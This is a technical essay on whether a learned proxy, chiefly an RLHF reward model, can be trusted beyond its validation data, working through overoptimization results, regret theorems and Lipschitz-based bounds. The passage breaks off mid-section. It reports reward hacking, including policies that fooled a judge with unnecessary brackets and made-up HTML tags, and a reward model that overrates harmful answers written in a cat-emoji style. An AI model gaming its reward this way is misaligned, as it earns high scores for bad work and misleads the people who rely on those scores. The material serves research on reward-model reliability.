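# Assumptions that could justify trusting a proxy beyond the data it was validated on

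## Why good validation results do not settle how a proxy behaves elsewhere

A proxy is a measured or learned score that people use in place of the quantity they want. For example, exam marks stand in for understanding, and citation counts for the worth of a paper. The standard case in machine learning is the reward model, a neural network that developers train on human comparisons to score any response a language model might produce. Developers use the scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several outputs. Humans judge almost none of those outputs, which is why developers build reward models.

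The proxy assigns each input x a value p(x). The target, t(x), is the quantity the proxy stands for, such as the judgement a person would reach about a response after considering it properly. The gap, p(x) − t(x), is positive where the proxy overrates the input. The validation data are the inputs for which someone observed and compared both values. They come from some distribution, whose support is the set of inputs it can produce. An input is off-distribution if the distribution rarely or never produces it.

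A small gap on the validation data does not by itself justify relying on the proxy at other inputs. A developer also needs a warrant, which is an assumption that, together with the validation data, implies a bound on the gap at those inputs.

### From human comparisons to a score

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual training procedure. Developers start with a language model they have fine-tuned to imitate example answers. They sample pairs of answers from this model, and a human annotator picks the better answer in each pair. They train a reward model on these picks, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

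The link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer a to a prompt s has a single value t(s, a), and that the chance of an annotator preferring a to b depends only on the difference in value:

Pr(a preferred to b | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[t(s, a) − t(s, b)]))

Two answers of equal value split the votes evenly. If their values differ by 1, the better answer gets 73% of the votes, and if they differ by 3, it gets 95%. To fit the reward model, developers replace t with the network's score p and adjust the weights to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward modeling from pairwise preferences.

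The formula uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream behavior, and should not read the raw score as an absolute utility. Computing the gap p − t therefore requires putting p and t on a common zero, and a gap that is constant across all answers to a prompt does not affect the choice among them.

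Reward models of this kind are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others in current use: automatic checks of mathematics and code against a known solution, and rubrics whose separate criteria a language model scores. A rubric score is also a proxy, and according to the paper, it depends strongly on the quality of the verifier.

### Why optimization leaves the validation data behind

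If developers used a reward model only to grade answers like those in its training pairs, ordinary held-out testing would serve them well. They use it to change which answers appear. In the common setup they reward high scores and penalize the new policy (the language model, regarded as a distribution over responses) for diverging from the reference policy it started as. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, write the resulting optimum as an exponential tilt:

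new probability of x ∝ exp(p(x)/β) × reference probability of x

Lowering the temperature β pushes the optimized policy harder toward high scores. Suppose one odd kind of response makes up one in a million of the reference policy's outputs, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above everything else. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies its relative weight by about 22,000, so it makes up about 2% of the new outputs. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million, and it makes up 99.8%. A tester sampling from the reference policy would need about a million draws to see one such response. This is why, as Higuchi and colleagues point out, a small prediction error on reference data does not control the value of the optimized policy.

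Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed this effect experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. They attribute the fall mainly to samples drifting out of the proxy's training distribution, where the relation between the proxy and gold scores weakens.

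More labels of the same kind help, but slowly. In a similar experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best attainable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, raises √(log M) by 40%. Ackermann and colleagues show that if the network cannot represent the human reward exactly, even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy need not produce the best reward model for a later policy, because the best fit to one region is generally not the best fit to another.

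They propose reweighting the old comparisons toward the answers that the new policy favors. This requires that the old policy could have produced those answers. A language model with the usual softmax output meets this requirement, because it gives every possible response a probability above zero. But for a reward model, answers that the old policy rarely produced are nearly as much of a problem as answers it could never produce. Their error bound grows by a factor of W if the new policy can make a pair of answers W times as probable as the old one did. Keeping the bound's sampling term constant then takes W² times as many comparisons, which is a million times as many when W is a thousand.

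Developers can also collect fresh human comparisons on the new outputs, which Ackermann and colleagues call costly and time-consuming. This helps, but each round of comparisons validates the proxy only on that round's outputs, and the next round of optimization produces different ones.

### One proxy, two targets

A toy case isolates the logical problem. Let the proxy be p(x) = x, and suppose a tester has compared it with the target at as many points of the interval [0, 1] as anyone could wish and found no error at all. Here are two targets that fit:

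- **Target A:** t(x) = x everywhere.
- **Target B:** t(x) = x up to x = 1, and t(x) = 2 − x beyond it.

| x | Proxy | Target A | Gap under A | Target B | Gap under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

An optimizer that maximizes the proxy over x from 0 to 3 will choose 3, which is the best available choice under A and the worst under B. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case. Longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model scores length, but past some point extra length stops improving the answer. They had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

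A and B predict exactly the same labels on [0, 1], so data from that interval cannot distinguish them. A Bayesian who starts with odds of nine to one in favor of A still has those odds after seeing the data. Held-out test sets and cross-validation do not help, since both only split up points from the same interval. The problem would remain even if B had no kink, because a target can be smooth to any order, agree with x up to 1 and then bend gently away.

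The toy case illustrates a general problem. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any fixed tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. They also bound how reliably a test can distinguish two candidate processes. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between the processes inside the window is ε, and the test uses n observations with noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever the test, its probability of giving the right verdict is at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ) under at least one of the two processes, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Targets A and B are identical on [0, 1], so ε is 0 and the bound is Φ(0) = ½, the same as a coin toss, however large n is.

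When ε is small but not zero, the result is weaker, because enough clean data can in principle separate the candidates. Aguilar and colleagues compare the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which nearly matches it between −π and π. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. In 300 noiseless trials, cross-validation within the original range selected the sine-type features 81% of the time and polynomial features otherwise. Validation on a narrow strip just outside that range selected correctly every time.

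That strip is useful, but it works by extending the range covered by validation. One label at x = 1.1 would distinguish A from B, since A predicts 1.1 and B predicts 0.9, but it would not rule out a third target that follows x up to 1.2 and then falls.

### What low test error does guarantee

One might object that [0, 1] is an unfair test because the validation distribution gives x = 3 zero probability, whereas a language model gives every string at least a little. Is low average error enough when every string has some probability?

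In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a two-part result. They measure harm by regret, the true value a policy forgoes compared with the best policy, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The favorable part is that if the data distribution gives every possible input some probability, a low enough expected test error guarantees that a policy optimized against the learned reward has low regret.

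How low the validation error must be depends on the smallest probability that the data distribution gives to any input. A simplified case is a single choice among responses with no penalty for divergence. Let ε now stand for the average size of the gap over the data distribution, and let m be the probability of the rarest response. The optimizer picks the response with the highest proxy score, which may not be the best one by true value. Since the proxy ranks the pick at least as high as the best response, the true value lost is at most the sum of the gap sizes at those two responses. Both have probability at least m, so this sum is at most ε/m. The loss therefore stays below L if ε is below L × m.

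For a language model, m, the probability of the rarest input, is extremely small. A 100-word response in which each word has probability one in ten given the words before it has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and other responses are far rarer. Nobody will train or test a reward model to that precision. The paper's general bound depends on the rarest input in the same way and is tight up to a constant factor, so a better proof will not make the guarantee practical.

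The unfavorable half of the result is that, for any test error fixed in advance, some realistic data distributions permit large regret. Suppose a bad policy produces outputs that almost never appear in the data distribution. A reward model can score those outputs far too highly, be exactly right everywhere else, and still stay within the permitted average error. Optimizing against that model then leads to those outputs. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model was trained on many harmful answers and penalizes them, but whose training data included hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A mistakenly high score for answers in that style adds almost nothing to the test error.

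Covering each rare style in the data does not help if there are too many of them. If the permitted error is ε and at least 1/ε bad policies have outputs that do not overlap, at least one of those policies gets a share of the data no larger than ε. With a permitted error of 0.01, a hundred non-overlapping harmful styles are enough to make every data distribution unsafe.

Penalizing divergence from the reference policy does not remove the problem either. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a version of the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback with this penalty, provided that the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability for each prompt. The tilt formula suggests why a response's low probability gives so little protection. For a one-in-a-million response to become as likely as all other responses combined, the reward model has to overrate it by about 14β,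 and for a one-in-a-trillion response, by about 28β.

This worst-case analysis shows that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not that training would produce that model. Fluri concedes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far the theorem explains failures seen in practice. The concession is fair, but a low test error still does not by itself justify trusting the model elsewhere. Someone who trusts it because deep learning often does better is relying on a belief about which functions training tends to find and how those functions compare with the target on untested inputs. That belief could justify the trust, but it needs support beyond the test error.

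### What could serve as a warrant

Aguilar and colleagues show how much an added assumption can affect a network's accuracy outside its training range. They trained two networks of identical architecture on the sine function between −π and π, giving one the raw number x and the other sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% within that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 156%, while the second's stayed at 0.3%. The training data were the same, and the difference came from the second network's inputs, through which the researchers had in effect built in the assumption that the function repeats.

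*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines extrapolation as inference about a function outside the support of the data and sorts the assumptions that make it meaningful into three rough groups.

*Parametric assumptions* fix the form of the function everywhere and leave only a few numbers to estimate from the data. If we assume the target in the toy case is a straight line, two points in [0, 1] determine it, so the target is A and the gap at 3 is zero. This reasoning would lead us to the same answer with the same confidence even if the target were not a straight line.

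*Functional constraints* are properties, such as monotonicity, periodicity or smoothness, that carry over from the support to the rest of the space. They usually give a range of possible target values. For example, if the target never decreases, then B is ruled out and t(3) is at least t(1), which is 1, so the proxy overrates x = 3 by at most 2. The proxy could still underrate x = 3 by a lot, but someone about to optimize it is mainly worried about overrating. Pfister and Bühlmann use a constraint of this kind, a limit on the function's derivatives.

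*Mechanistic assumptions* draw on knowledge of the process behind the values. An engineer can measure gravity in a laboratory and use it to work out the energy a rocket needs, because the physics is the same in both places. A drug trial on adults gives much less reliable guidance about infants, because the mechanism is only partly understood. In the toy case, if x is the number of errors an editor has removed from a text, and each removal is worth the same, A follows. If x is the amount of salt in a soup, we can expect something like B without data beyond x = 1.

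The candidate assumptions for reward models fit this scheme fairly well. Limits on how steeply a function may change (its Lipschitz constant) and on its complexity relative to a chosen kernel (its RKHS norm) are functional constraints. The assumption that a causal relation holds across settings is mechanistic, as is knowledge of how the evaluator computes its score. Statistical regularities in the error are harder to classify, because some amount to a parametric form for the error and others to a looser constraint on it.

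No property of the proxy, even a proven one, bounds the gap without an assumption about the target or the gap itself. The owner of a reward model can evaluate p at any input, differentiate it and read its weights. But in the toy case, p is the same straight line of slope 1 whether the target is A or B, so the owner can't tell which target it is by examining p.

An assumption about the target can be enough, because p is known and any bound on t(x) therefore gives a bound on the gap. But evidence for such an assumption comes only from inputs where somebody obtained a judgement. One can also make an assumption about the gap directly, which is sometimes more plausible. A proxy and a target might each be far too irregular to describe while the difference between them stays simple, just as two thermometers in a storm can both fluctuate while one reads half a degree above the other all night. However,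 the gap is no easier to inspect than the target, because nobody can observe the gap without observing the target.

Experiments with gold reward models avoid this difficulty. Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters to generate the preferences, so they could query their target on every response the optimizer found. With human preferences, the target is "never observed", in the words of their formal setup. Gao and colleagues say that the transfer from their synthetic setting to the real one still needs to be validated, partly because reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. The gold model is also a proxy, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses a reference evaluator of this kind trained on preference labels for a fixed collection of stories, cautions that agreement with those labels does not establish reliable preferences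 on responses that later policies generate.

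## Lipschitz bounds on the gap between proxy and target

The simplest functional constraint limits how fast a function can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz with respect to a distance d if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for every pair of inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. For a function on the number line with ordinary distance, the constant is the steepest slope of its graph. If the proxy and the target have finite Lipschitz constants Lp and Lt, measuring the gap between them at one input also limits how large the gap can be at nearby inputs.

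### From one validated input to its neighbors

Let x₀ be a validated input and x any other input. Between x₀ and x, the gap changes by the change in the proxy minus the change in the target:

[p(x) − t(x)] − [p(x₀) − t(x₀)] = [p(x) − p(x₀)] − [t(x) − t(x₀)]

On the right-hand side, the change in the proxy is at most Lp·d(x, x₀) in size, and the change in the target is at most Lt·d(x, x₀). In the worst case one rises while the other falls, and the sizes add up:

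|p(x) − t(x)| ≤ |p(x₀) − t(x₀)| + (Lp + Lt)·d(x, x₀)

This holds for every validated x₀, so a developer can use whichever one gives the smallest total, which is often the nearest.

In the toy case, the proxy is p(x) = x and a tester has found no error on [0, 1]. The proxy and both candidate targets have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The validated point nearest to x = 3 is x = 1, at distance 2, so the gap at 3 is at most 0 + (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. Under target B, which turns downward at x = 1, the gap at 3 is exactly 4, so no smaller bound follows from the two constants alone. The bound grows linearly with distance from [0, 1], and B reaches it at every point beyond 1.

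If we can run the proxy at x, we know p(x) and don't need Lp to bound the gap. The target t(x) must lie within Lt·d(x, x₀) of t(x₀), which in the toy case puts t(3) between −1 and 3. Since p(3) is 3, the gap p(3) − t(3) is between 0 and 4, so the proxy's score cannot be too low. Lp is useful for guaranteeing a bound on the gap for every input within some distance of x₀, before an optimizer has picked one. A developer can in principle bound Lp from the network's weights, whereas evidence about Lt has to come from judged examples.

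The same reasoning can also show that a proxy is wrong about an answer nobody has read. Suppose Lt is 1, the reward model is exactly right about one answer, and it scores another answer 6 points higher, though the two are only 0.5 apart. The second answer's target score can be at most 0.5 points higher than the first's, so the reward model overrates the second answer by at least 5.5 points.

Reward models learn only differences in value between answers to the same prompt, but the bound also applies to these differences. If the proxy's predicted difference between answers a₀ and b₀ is off by e, then its predicted difference between answers a and b to the same prompt is off by at most e + (Lp + Lt) × [d(a, a₀) + d(b, b₀)], where Lp and Lt are the Lipschitz constants of the proxy and the target, and d is the distance between answers.

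Suppose that every candidate answer lies within distance r of some validated answer whose gap is at most ε. Every candidate's gap is then at most ε + (Lp + Lt)r, and an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring candidate loses at most twice that in true value. This bound does not depend on probabilities, unlike the guarantee that Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved. It covers an answer that the starting policy would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰ draws just as well as a common one, so long as a validated answer lies close to it.

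Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of the same form for teams of agents, such as warehouse robots, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They train one policy on several tasks and ask how far it falls short of the best policy on an unseen task. They assume that the value of any fixed policy differs between two tasks by at most L times the distance between them. The shortfall on the unseen task is then at most the worst shortfall on a training task plus 2L times the distance to the nearest training task. The factor of 2 arises because the trained policy may do worse on the new task while the best available policy does better, each by up to L times that distance.

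Under this bound, adding new tasks can reduce the distance term, but adding more recordings of the same tasks cannot. The experiments fit this. In the warehouse environment, extra data from a fixed set of tasks raised performance on those tasks while performance on unseen tasks leveled off, and adding tasks helped much more. But one would expect the same pattern without a Lipschitz assumption, so it is weak evidence for the assumption.

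### The average gap under a new distribution

A developer may want to bound the average gap over everything the optimized policy produces. That requires a distance between distributions. Imagine the validation distribution P as a pile of earth and the new distribution Q as another pile of the same size. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. The Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) is the average distance the earth travels under the cheapest plan:

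W₁(P, Q) = min E[d(x, y)], over all ways of pairing x drawn from P with y drawn from Q

Under the cheapest plan, each new input y is paired with an old input x. Applying the pointwise bound to every pair and averaging gives

average of |p − t| under Q ≤ average of |p − t| under P + (Lp + Lt)·W₁(P, Q)

*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) proves this for two functions with the same Lipschitz constant K, so the factor is 2K. It argues that the assumption is modest because the linear maps and activation functions in a neural network are all Lipschitz and regularization usually keeps the weights from growing large. This is reasonable for the trained network, but it does not apply to the function that generates the correct labels, because nobody trained or regularized that function.

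The paper's main theorem avoids assuming that the labeling function is Lipschitz by adding a term λ to the bound. This term is the smallest total error that any K-Lipschitz classifier achieves on the old and new distributions. λ may be large if the labels change abruptly in the new region, and calculating it requires labels from that region, so the developer still needs to know how the labels behave there.

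The average (Wasserstein) bound can be looser than the pointwise one. In the toy case, let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let Q always produce 3. The probability mass moves an average distance of 2.5, so the Wasserstein bound is 2 × 2.5 = 5, compared with 4 for the pointwise bound. The Wasserstein bound is larger because it averages the distance to 3 from all of [0, 1], while the pointwise bound uses only the distance from the validated point at 1. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) shows more generally that a bound based on the distance to the nearest labeled point is tighter than the Wasserstein bound if both functions are Lipschitz and the network fits its labeled points exactly. However, the Wasserstein bound needs only the average gap on the validation distribution, which a tester can estimate without knowing the gap at any particular input.

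*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the more general assumption that the proxy's error for a policy is at most ε(r), where r is the policy's distance from the starting policy and ε is any non-decreasing function. The Wasserstein bound is the case in which ε is a straight line. As the paper notes, a constant ε always exists if rewards are bounded, so the assumption is useful only if ε is informative at the distances in question. If proxy and target both lie between 0 and 1, their gap can never exceed 1. With Lp + Lt = 2, the Wasserstein bound reaches 1 at a distance of one half and adds nothing beyond that. The bound is also only an upper limit, since a policy may move far from its starting point without entering the regions where the proxy is wrong.

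### Assuming that slopes stay within the observed range

A Lipschitz bound requires someone to supply Lt, and it limits increases and decreases equally. Pfister and Bühlmann make a stronger assumption that takes its limits from the data. In every direction, the function's slope over the whole space must stay between the lowest and highest slopes it has inside the observed region D. They describe this as assuming that "nothing unexpected happens" to the derivatives outside the data.

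Let v be the direction from a point x₀ in D to a new input x, and let s_min(v) and s_max(v) be the lowest and highest slopes of t in that direction anywhere in D. The first-order bounds are:

- **Lower bound on t(x):** the largest value, over all x₀ in D, of t(x₀) + s_min(v)·‖x − x₀‖
- **Upper bound on t(x):** the smallest value, over all x₀ in D, of t(x₀) + s_max(v)·‖x − x₀‖

In the toy case, the target has slope 1 everywhere on [0, 1], so s_min and s_max are both 1. With x₀ = 1, both bounds at x = 3 equal 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Under the assumption, t(3) must therefore be 3, as in target A, and the gap is zero.

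Target B has a kink at 1, and the method requires a differentiable function, so let B's slope fall steadily from 1 to −1 between x = 1 and x = 1.1. This rounded B still agrees with the proxy everywhere on [0, 1], so no validation data from that interval can rule it out, but the assumption does, because a slope of −1 never occurs inside [0, 1]. If the rounded B is the true target, the proxy's gap at x = 3 is 3.9, while the method gives exactly zero.

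A little more data can change the answer. Suppose the tester extends validation to x = 1.2 and the truth is the rounded B. The observed slopes now run from −1 to 1, and t(1.2) is 0.9. The bounds at x = 3 become 0.9 ± 1.8, or −0.9 to 2.7, which excludes the earlier answer of 3. The method gives the narrowest bounds when the observed slopes vary least, and they may vary little simply because the tester looked at a narrow region. This is a danger for a reward model validated only on the ordinary outputs of one policy.

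The assumption has an advantage over a single Lipschitz constant because it treats directions separately. If the target depends on only one feature of the input, its slope along all the others is zero, and the bounds stay tight however far the others move. Pfister and Bühlmann tested this in simulations where half the test points lay outside the observed region. Ranking points by distance to the nearest observation identified only the half inside the region as reliable. Ranking them by the width of the bounds identified about three quarters of all points, including many outside the region.

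They also tried the method on two datasets, predicting a tree's leaf mass from its crown area and the age of an abalone, a kind of shellfish, from its size and weight. They divided each dataset into eight ranges of crown area or shell length, withheld one range at a time, and computed intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values. Standard methods fell short of 80% on some withheld ranges. The intervals widened by the extrapolation bounds did not, though they were somewhat too wide. The researchers take this as evidence that the assumption holds for both datasets, but say that guarantees for extrapolation must rest on "uncheckable conditions". They could check coverage here because other people had already measured the withheld trees and abalone. A tree's leaf mass also presumably varies more steadily with its crown area than an answer's quality varies with its wording.

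### Sharp jumps as a sign of error

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the Lipschitz assumption to guide training. They assume the true reward is L-Lipschitz in the response, so the true values of two responses within distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. A pair is "sharp" if its responses are that close but their proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ.

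The paper's proposition says that sharp pairs make the proxy a worse predictor of human preferences. Let σ be the function that turns a difference in value into a probability of preference in the Bradley–Terry model. For a sharp pair, the proxy gives the higher-scoring response a probability above σ(K) of winning. The true probability is at most σ(Lδ). The two probabilities therefore differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ), and a standard inequality turns this difference into a minimum cost in preference loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the annotators' picks. Averaged over pairs of responses from the current policy,

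excess preference loss ≥ 2·[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × (share of pairs that are sharp)

where the excess is measured against the loss of the true reward itself. For example, let Lδ = 1 and K = 3. The true preference is then at most 73% and the proxy predicts more than 95%. Each sharp pair adds at least 2 × 0.22², or about 0.1, and if a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.01.

A developer cannot measure this loss on new responses without new human labels, so the paper penalizes sharpness instead. Its method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the training objective. The policy gradient points in the direction in parameter space in which the expected score rises fastest, and the longer it is, the more a small change to the parameters can change the score. The penalty therefore favors flat maxima, where nearby parameter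 settings score almost as well. A further proposition links this flatness to a lower probability of sharp pairs, assuming that the policy's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with fixed covariance and that the proxy is smooth.

To apply the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and compute it again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

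They compared the method with the usual penalty for diverging from the starting policy (the KL penalty) and with no penalty. The first three rows below show how often a trained model's answers to general instructions beat reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also labeled the reward model's training pairs. The last two rows show accuracy on school math problems after training against scores from a small language-model judge that had access to the correct answers.

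| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger mathematics model answered 37.5% of the problems correctly before training, so training it against the judge with no penalty nearly destroyed its ability to solve them. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. In the run the paper plots, the gradient grew as this behavior began.

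The most direct evidence that flatness tracks accuracy comes from a summarization task with a gold reward model in place of human judges. Throughout training, the researchers measured the proxy's preference loss on the current policy's outputs. With strong gradient regularization, the loss fell below its initial value, so the proxy became more accurate on the new outputs than it had been on outputs from the policy that supplied its training data. They did not see this with the KL penalty. They also tried to reach flat maxima indirectly, by resetting the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy every few hundred steps. On the same task, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Within each cycle, the gradient spiked and then shrank, and the proxy's preference loss fell as the gradient shrank.

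These results support gradient regularization, but they are not strong evidence that the true reward is Lipschitz, because the method also helped on tasks where the true reward may not be continuous. When a program checked the mathematics answers exactly, gradient regularization raised the smaller model's accuracy to 56.2%, from 52.1% with no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this gain to the model spending less effort on easy points for formatting. They concede that the true reward in such tasks could be nonzero only for the one correct answer in the right format, which is not a continuous function under any ordinary notion of distance.

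The proposition also does not show that a proxy without sharp pairs is accurate, only that sharp pairs imply error. In the toy case, the proxy's slope is 1 everywhere, so no pair is sharper than a target with constant 1 would permit, but the gap under target B still reaches 4. The length-scoring reward model that Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe could develop an error just as gradually, with each added word raising the score slightly. The paper on gradient regularization acknowledges that the method could lead the policy to flat but wrong maxima if the proxy has them, though the researchers did not observe this in their experiments. A developer who monitored the gradient would see no sign of this error.

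### What makes two texts close?

All of these bounds depend on a distance between inputs. A distance is easy to choose for numbers, but Ackermann and colleagues say it is difficult to define one between language model responses. Their theory treats responses as points in a continuous space, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens. Pfister and Bühlmann's method has a similar difficulty with text, because it allows categorical inputs only if no extrapolation occurs in those categories, and every word is a choice among categories.

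An obvious way to measure the distance between two answers is to count the words that differ. Suppose a user asks whether a poisonous wild mushroom is edible. The answers "It is edible" and "It is poisonous" differ by one word, and a considered judge might put them 10 points apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so Lt is at least 10. If the values of all possible answers span 20 points, the bound then rules out nothing for answers that differ by two or more words. Word count can also exaggerate differences, since a faithful paraphrase of a 100-word answer might change nearly every word and leave the value as it was. Using the fraction of words changed instead of the number does not help, because in a 100-word answer the distance shrinks by a factor of 100 and Lt grows by the same factor.

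The same problem arises outside of text. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) studies agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings and derives a Wasserstein bound on the error in a plan's estimated value. The paper calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable" to this bound, because if value can jump between neighboring states, a small error in the predicted next state can cause a large error in the estimated value.

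Some distances make every bounded target smooth but make the bound uninformative. For example, if any two different texts are at distance 1, Lt is just the largest difference in value between any two texts. As *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes, the Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The average bound therefore allows the worst possible change on all of the probability that moved. This is true of any bounded function, so it gives no reason to trust the proxy.

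Defining the distance between two texts as |t(x) − t(y)| instead would make Lt, the Lipschitz constant of the target t, at most 1 for any target. But measuring the distance to a new text would then require a judgement of that text, and anyone who has that judgement can compute the gap between proxy and target directly.

A useful distance must be computable without human judgement and still separate texts of different value. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in a representation that captures meaning, such as the hidden states of the language model being trained. This handles some forms of cheating well. For example, a harmful answer and a copy of it in the cat-emoji style from Fluri's example differ in many characters but have the same meaning, so a judge would presumably value them about equally. If the representation places them close together and the reward model scores the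 copy much higher, the pair is sharp and exposes the error. Under a distance that counts changed characters, the two texts would be far apart, and the jump in score could seem legitimate.

If the representation puts the mushroom answers at distance 0.01, Lt is at least 1,000. If it maps them to the same point, no finite Lt exists. The bound is informative only if the representation separates every pair of texts whose values differ substantially, including pairs that nobody has judged. Assuming this is already a strong claim about the target off-distribution, and most of the reassurance the bound seems to offer comes from that assumption.

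The distance and the proxy may also be insensitive to the same differences between answers. In these experiments, the reward model started from the same fine-tuned language model as the policy. If that model represents "edible" and "poisonous" answers almost identically, the distance between them will be small and the reward model will probably give them similar scores, so neither measure would reveal a problem. If the hidden states come from the policy itself, the distances also change as training updates the policy.

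*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) studies how to search for likely continuations of a text. It measures the distance between two candidate tokens by how much the language model's predictions for the following token differ. It then assumes that the best scores attainable after the two candidates differ by at most a constant times this distance. The distance suits this target because the score is the log-probability that the model assigns to the text, which comes from the same predictions. Human judgements have no such connection to the model's predictions. A full stop may well be the most likely next token after both "edible" and "poisonous", so the two words could be close by this measure even though people would judge the resulting texts very differently.

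Hidaoui and colleagues had to make a similar compromise. They define the distance between two tasks as the largest difference in rewards and in transition probabilities, and derive the smoothness they need from the continuity of those quantities. They warn that this smoothness may fail for families of tasks with "abrupt structural changes". They cannot compute the distance to a test task directly, so in practice they compare hand-picked descriptions of the tasks, such as the number of agents and the size of the grid, which the proof does not cover.

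*Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses a weaker assumption. It pairs old inputs with new ones and allows the target to change by more than λ times the distance between them in a share φ(λ) of the pairs. In the bound on the gap, λ then replaces Lt, and the violating pairs add at most φ(λ) times the span of the target's values. If the values span 20 points and 1% of the pairs violate the limit, those pairs add at most 0.2 points on average. This weaker assumption seems much more plausible for text, where most small edits are harmless. However, the new inputs come from the optimized policy, and optimization favors responses that the proxy overrates. A developer who finds few violations among the starting policy's outputs cannot assume that they will stay rare, since optimization can make a very rare kind of response dominate the outputs.

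## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a neural reward model

Both constants in the Lipschitz bound on the gap are hard to find, even the proxy's constant Lp, even though a developer can read the network's weights. Computing Lp exactly is intractable in general. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models and the reward models built from them, the upper bounds that people can compute are either far too large to use or involve a large loss of accuracy.

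### Multiplying the layers

A simple neural network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, with nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two inputs further apart, so its constant is 1. If one layer stretches differences by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 5, together they stretch them by at most 15. The product of all the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

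The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and leaves x₂ unchanged. After a ReLU, the second layer discards the first number and multiplies the second by 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the output is 10·max(0, x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is 10. The bound is loose because the first layer stretches only x₁, which doesn't affect the output.

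ReLU also adds slack to the product bound. A network with two hidden units can compute the function x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the product bound is 2, which would be the slope if both units were active at once. No input activates both. In general, n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, each with its own slope, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope that any input reaches.

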